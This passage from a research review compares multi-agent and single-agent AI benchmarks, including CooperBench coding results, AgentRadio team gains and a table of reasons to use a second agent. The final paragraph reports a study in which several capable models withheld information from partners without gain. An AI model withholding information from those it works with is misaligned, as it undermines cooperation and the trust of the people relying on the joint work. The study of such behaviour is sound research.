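The 652 tasks come from 34 groups of features for 12 open-source libraries. Within a group, every pair of features makes one task, so a group of six produces 15. For each group, the researchers wrote a joint solution that passes all the tests, which shows that the features are compatible. But the features touch related code, and in 77.3% of the tasks the separate reference solutions conflict.

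Each agent sees only its own feature and works on its own copy of the code. It can send messages but cannot look at its partner's changes. When both have finished, the harness merges their work and runs the tests for both features. In the solo comparison, one agent receives both features:

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 tasks (48%) | 183 tasks (28%) |
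| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 (47%) | 168 (26%) |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 (36%) | 91 (14%) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 (22%) | 87 (13%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 41 (6%) | 30 (5%) |

Across the five models, all from 2025, pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents.

Messages reduced merge conflicts but didn't raise the success rate. GPT-5 pairs completed about 28% of the tasks whether or not they could communicate. For example, one pair that failed had to add different options to the same function. The two agents exchanged ten messages, mostly about which lines each would edit, but never confirmed the default value of one option. One agent had correctly set it to "false", and the other reported it as "true".

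The solo comparison measures the full penalty for splitting the work, including the effects of separate copies of the code and the merge at the end, so it doesn't isolate the effect of poor communication. It also doesn't test delegation in the sense of the Northfield task, because the harness divides the work before either agent begins.

### What changes as single agents improve?

A team that helps because one agent runs out of context may lose its advantage when a better model appears. In *AgentRadio*, Ren, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested their messaging system on 124 difficult questions about large codebases. A single agent with Claude Opus 4.6 answered 32.3% correctly, and a team of four answered 62.1%, at about six times the cost. The extra spending alone does not explain the gain, since the best of six complete solo runs reached only 37.9%. But a single agent with the newer Opus 4.8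 reached 57.2%, closing 25 of the 30 points between the original agent and the team. A team using the newer model might score higher still.

Differences in skill between models are similarly temporary. If one model becomes best at everything, DecisionBench's main agents will have little reason to call the others for better results. They may still have reason to call a cheaper model for easy work, so the benchmark could remain useful for studying cost.

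As single agents approach a perfect score on CooperBench's tasks, fewer of the pairs' failures will come from difficulty with the coding, so comparing pairs with single agents will show more clearly what agents lose by working separately. But users will have less reason to split such small jobs between two agents, unless the agents work for different people.

Separate permissions and private information, by contrast, keep their effect as long as the restrictions hold. These differences affect what each type of benchmark can measure:

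| Why use a second agent? | Examples | Effect of stronger single agents | Best suited to measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has other permissions | EntCollabBench, CalBench | Delegation stays necessary | Finding the right colleague and making a complete request |
| It has private information | HiddenBench, the maze task | Communication stays necessary | Sharing and combining facts |
| It has other skills | DecisionBench | The gain in quality may disappear | Deciding whether to ask for help, and whom to ask |
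| It adds context or saves time | MS-Eval, the AgentRadio experiment | The advantage may shrink | Whether a team is worth its cost |
| The harness has split the work | CooperBench | The solo comparison becomes clearer | Working on related parts without conflict |

A task that requires delegation can still become too easy to separate good models, as GPT-5's results in the maze task suggest. But stronger models do not always cooperate better. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight models on a task where helping carried no penalty. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several of the capable models withheld information from their partners even though they gained nothing by it.
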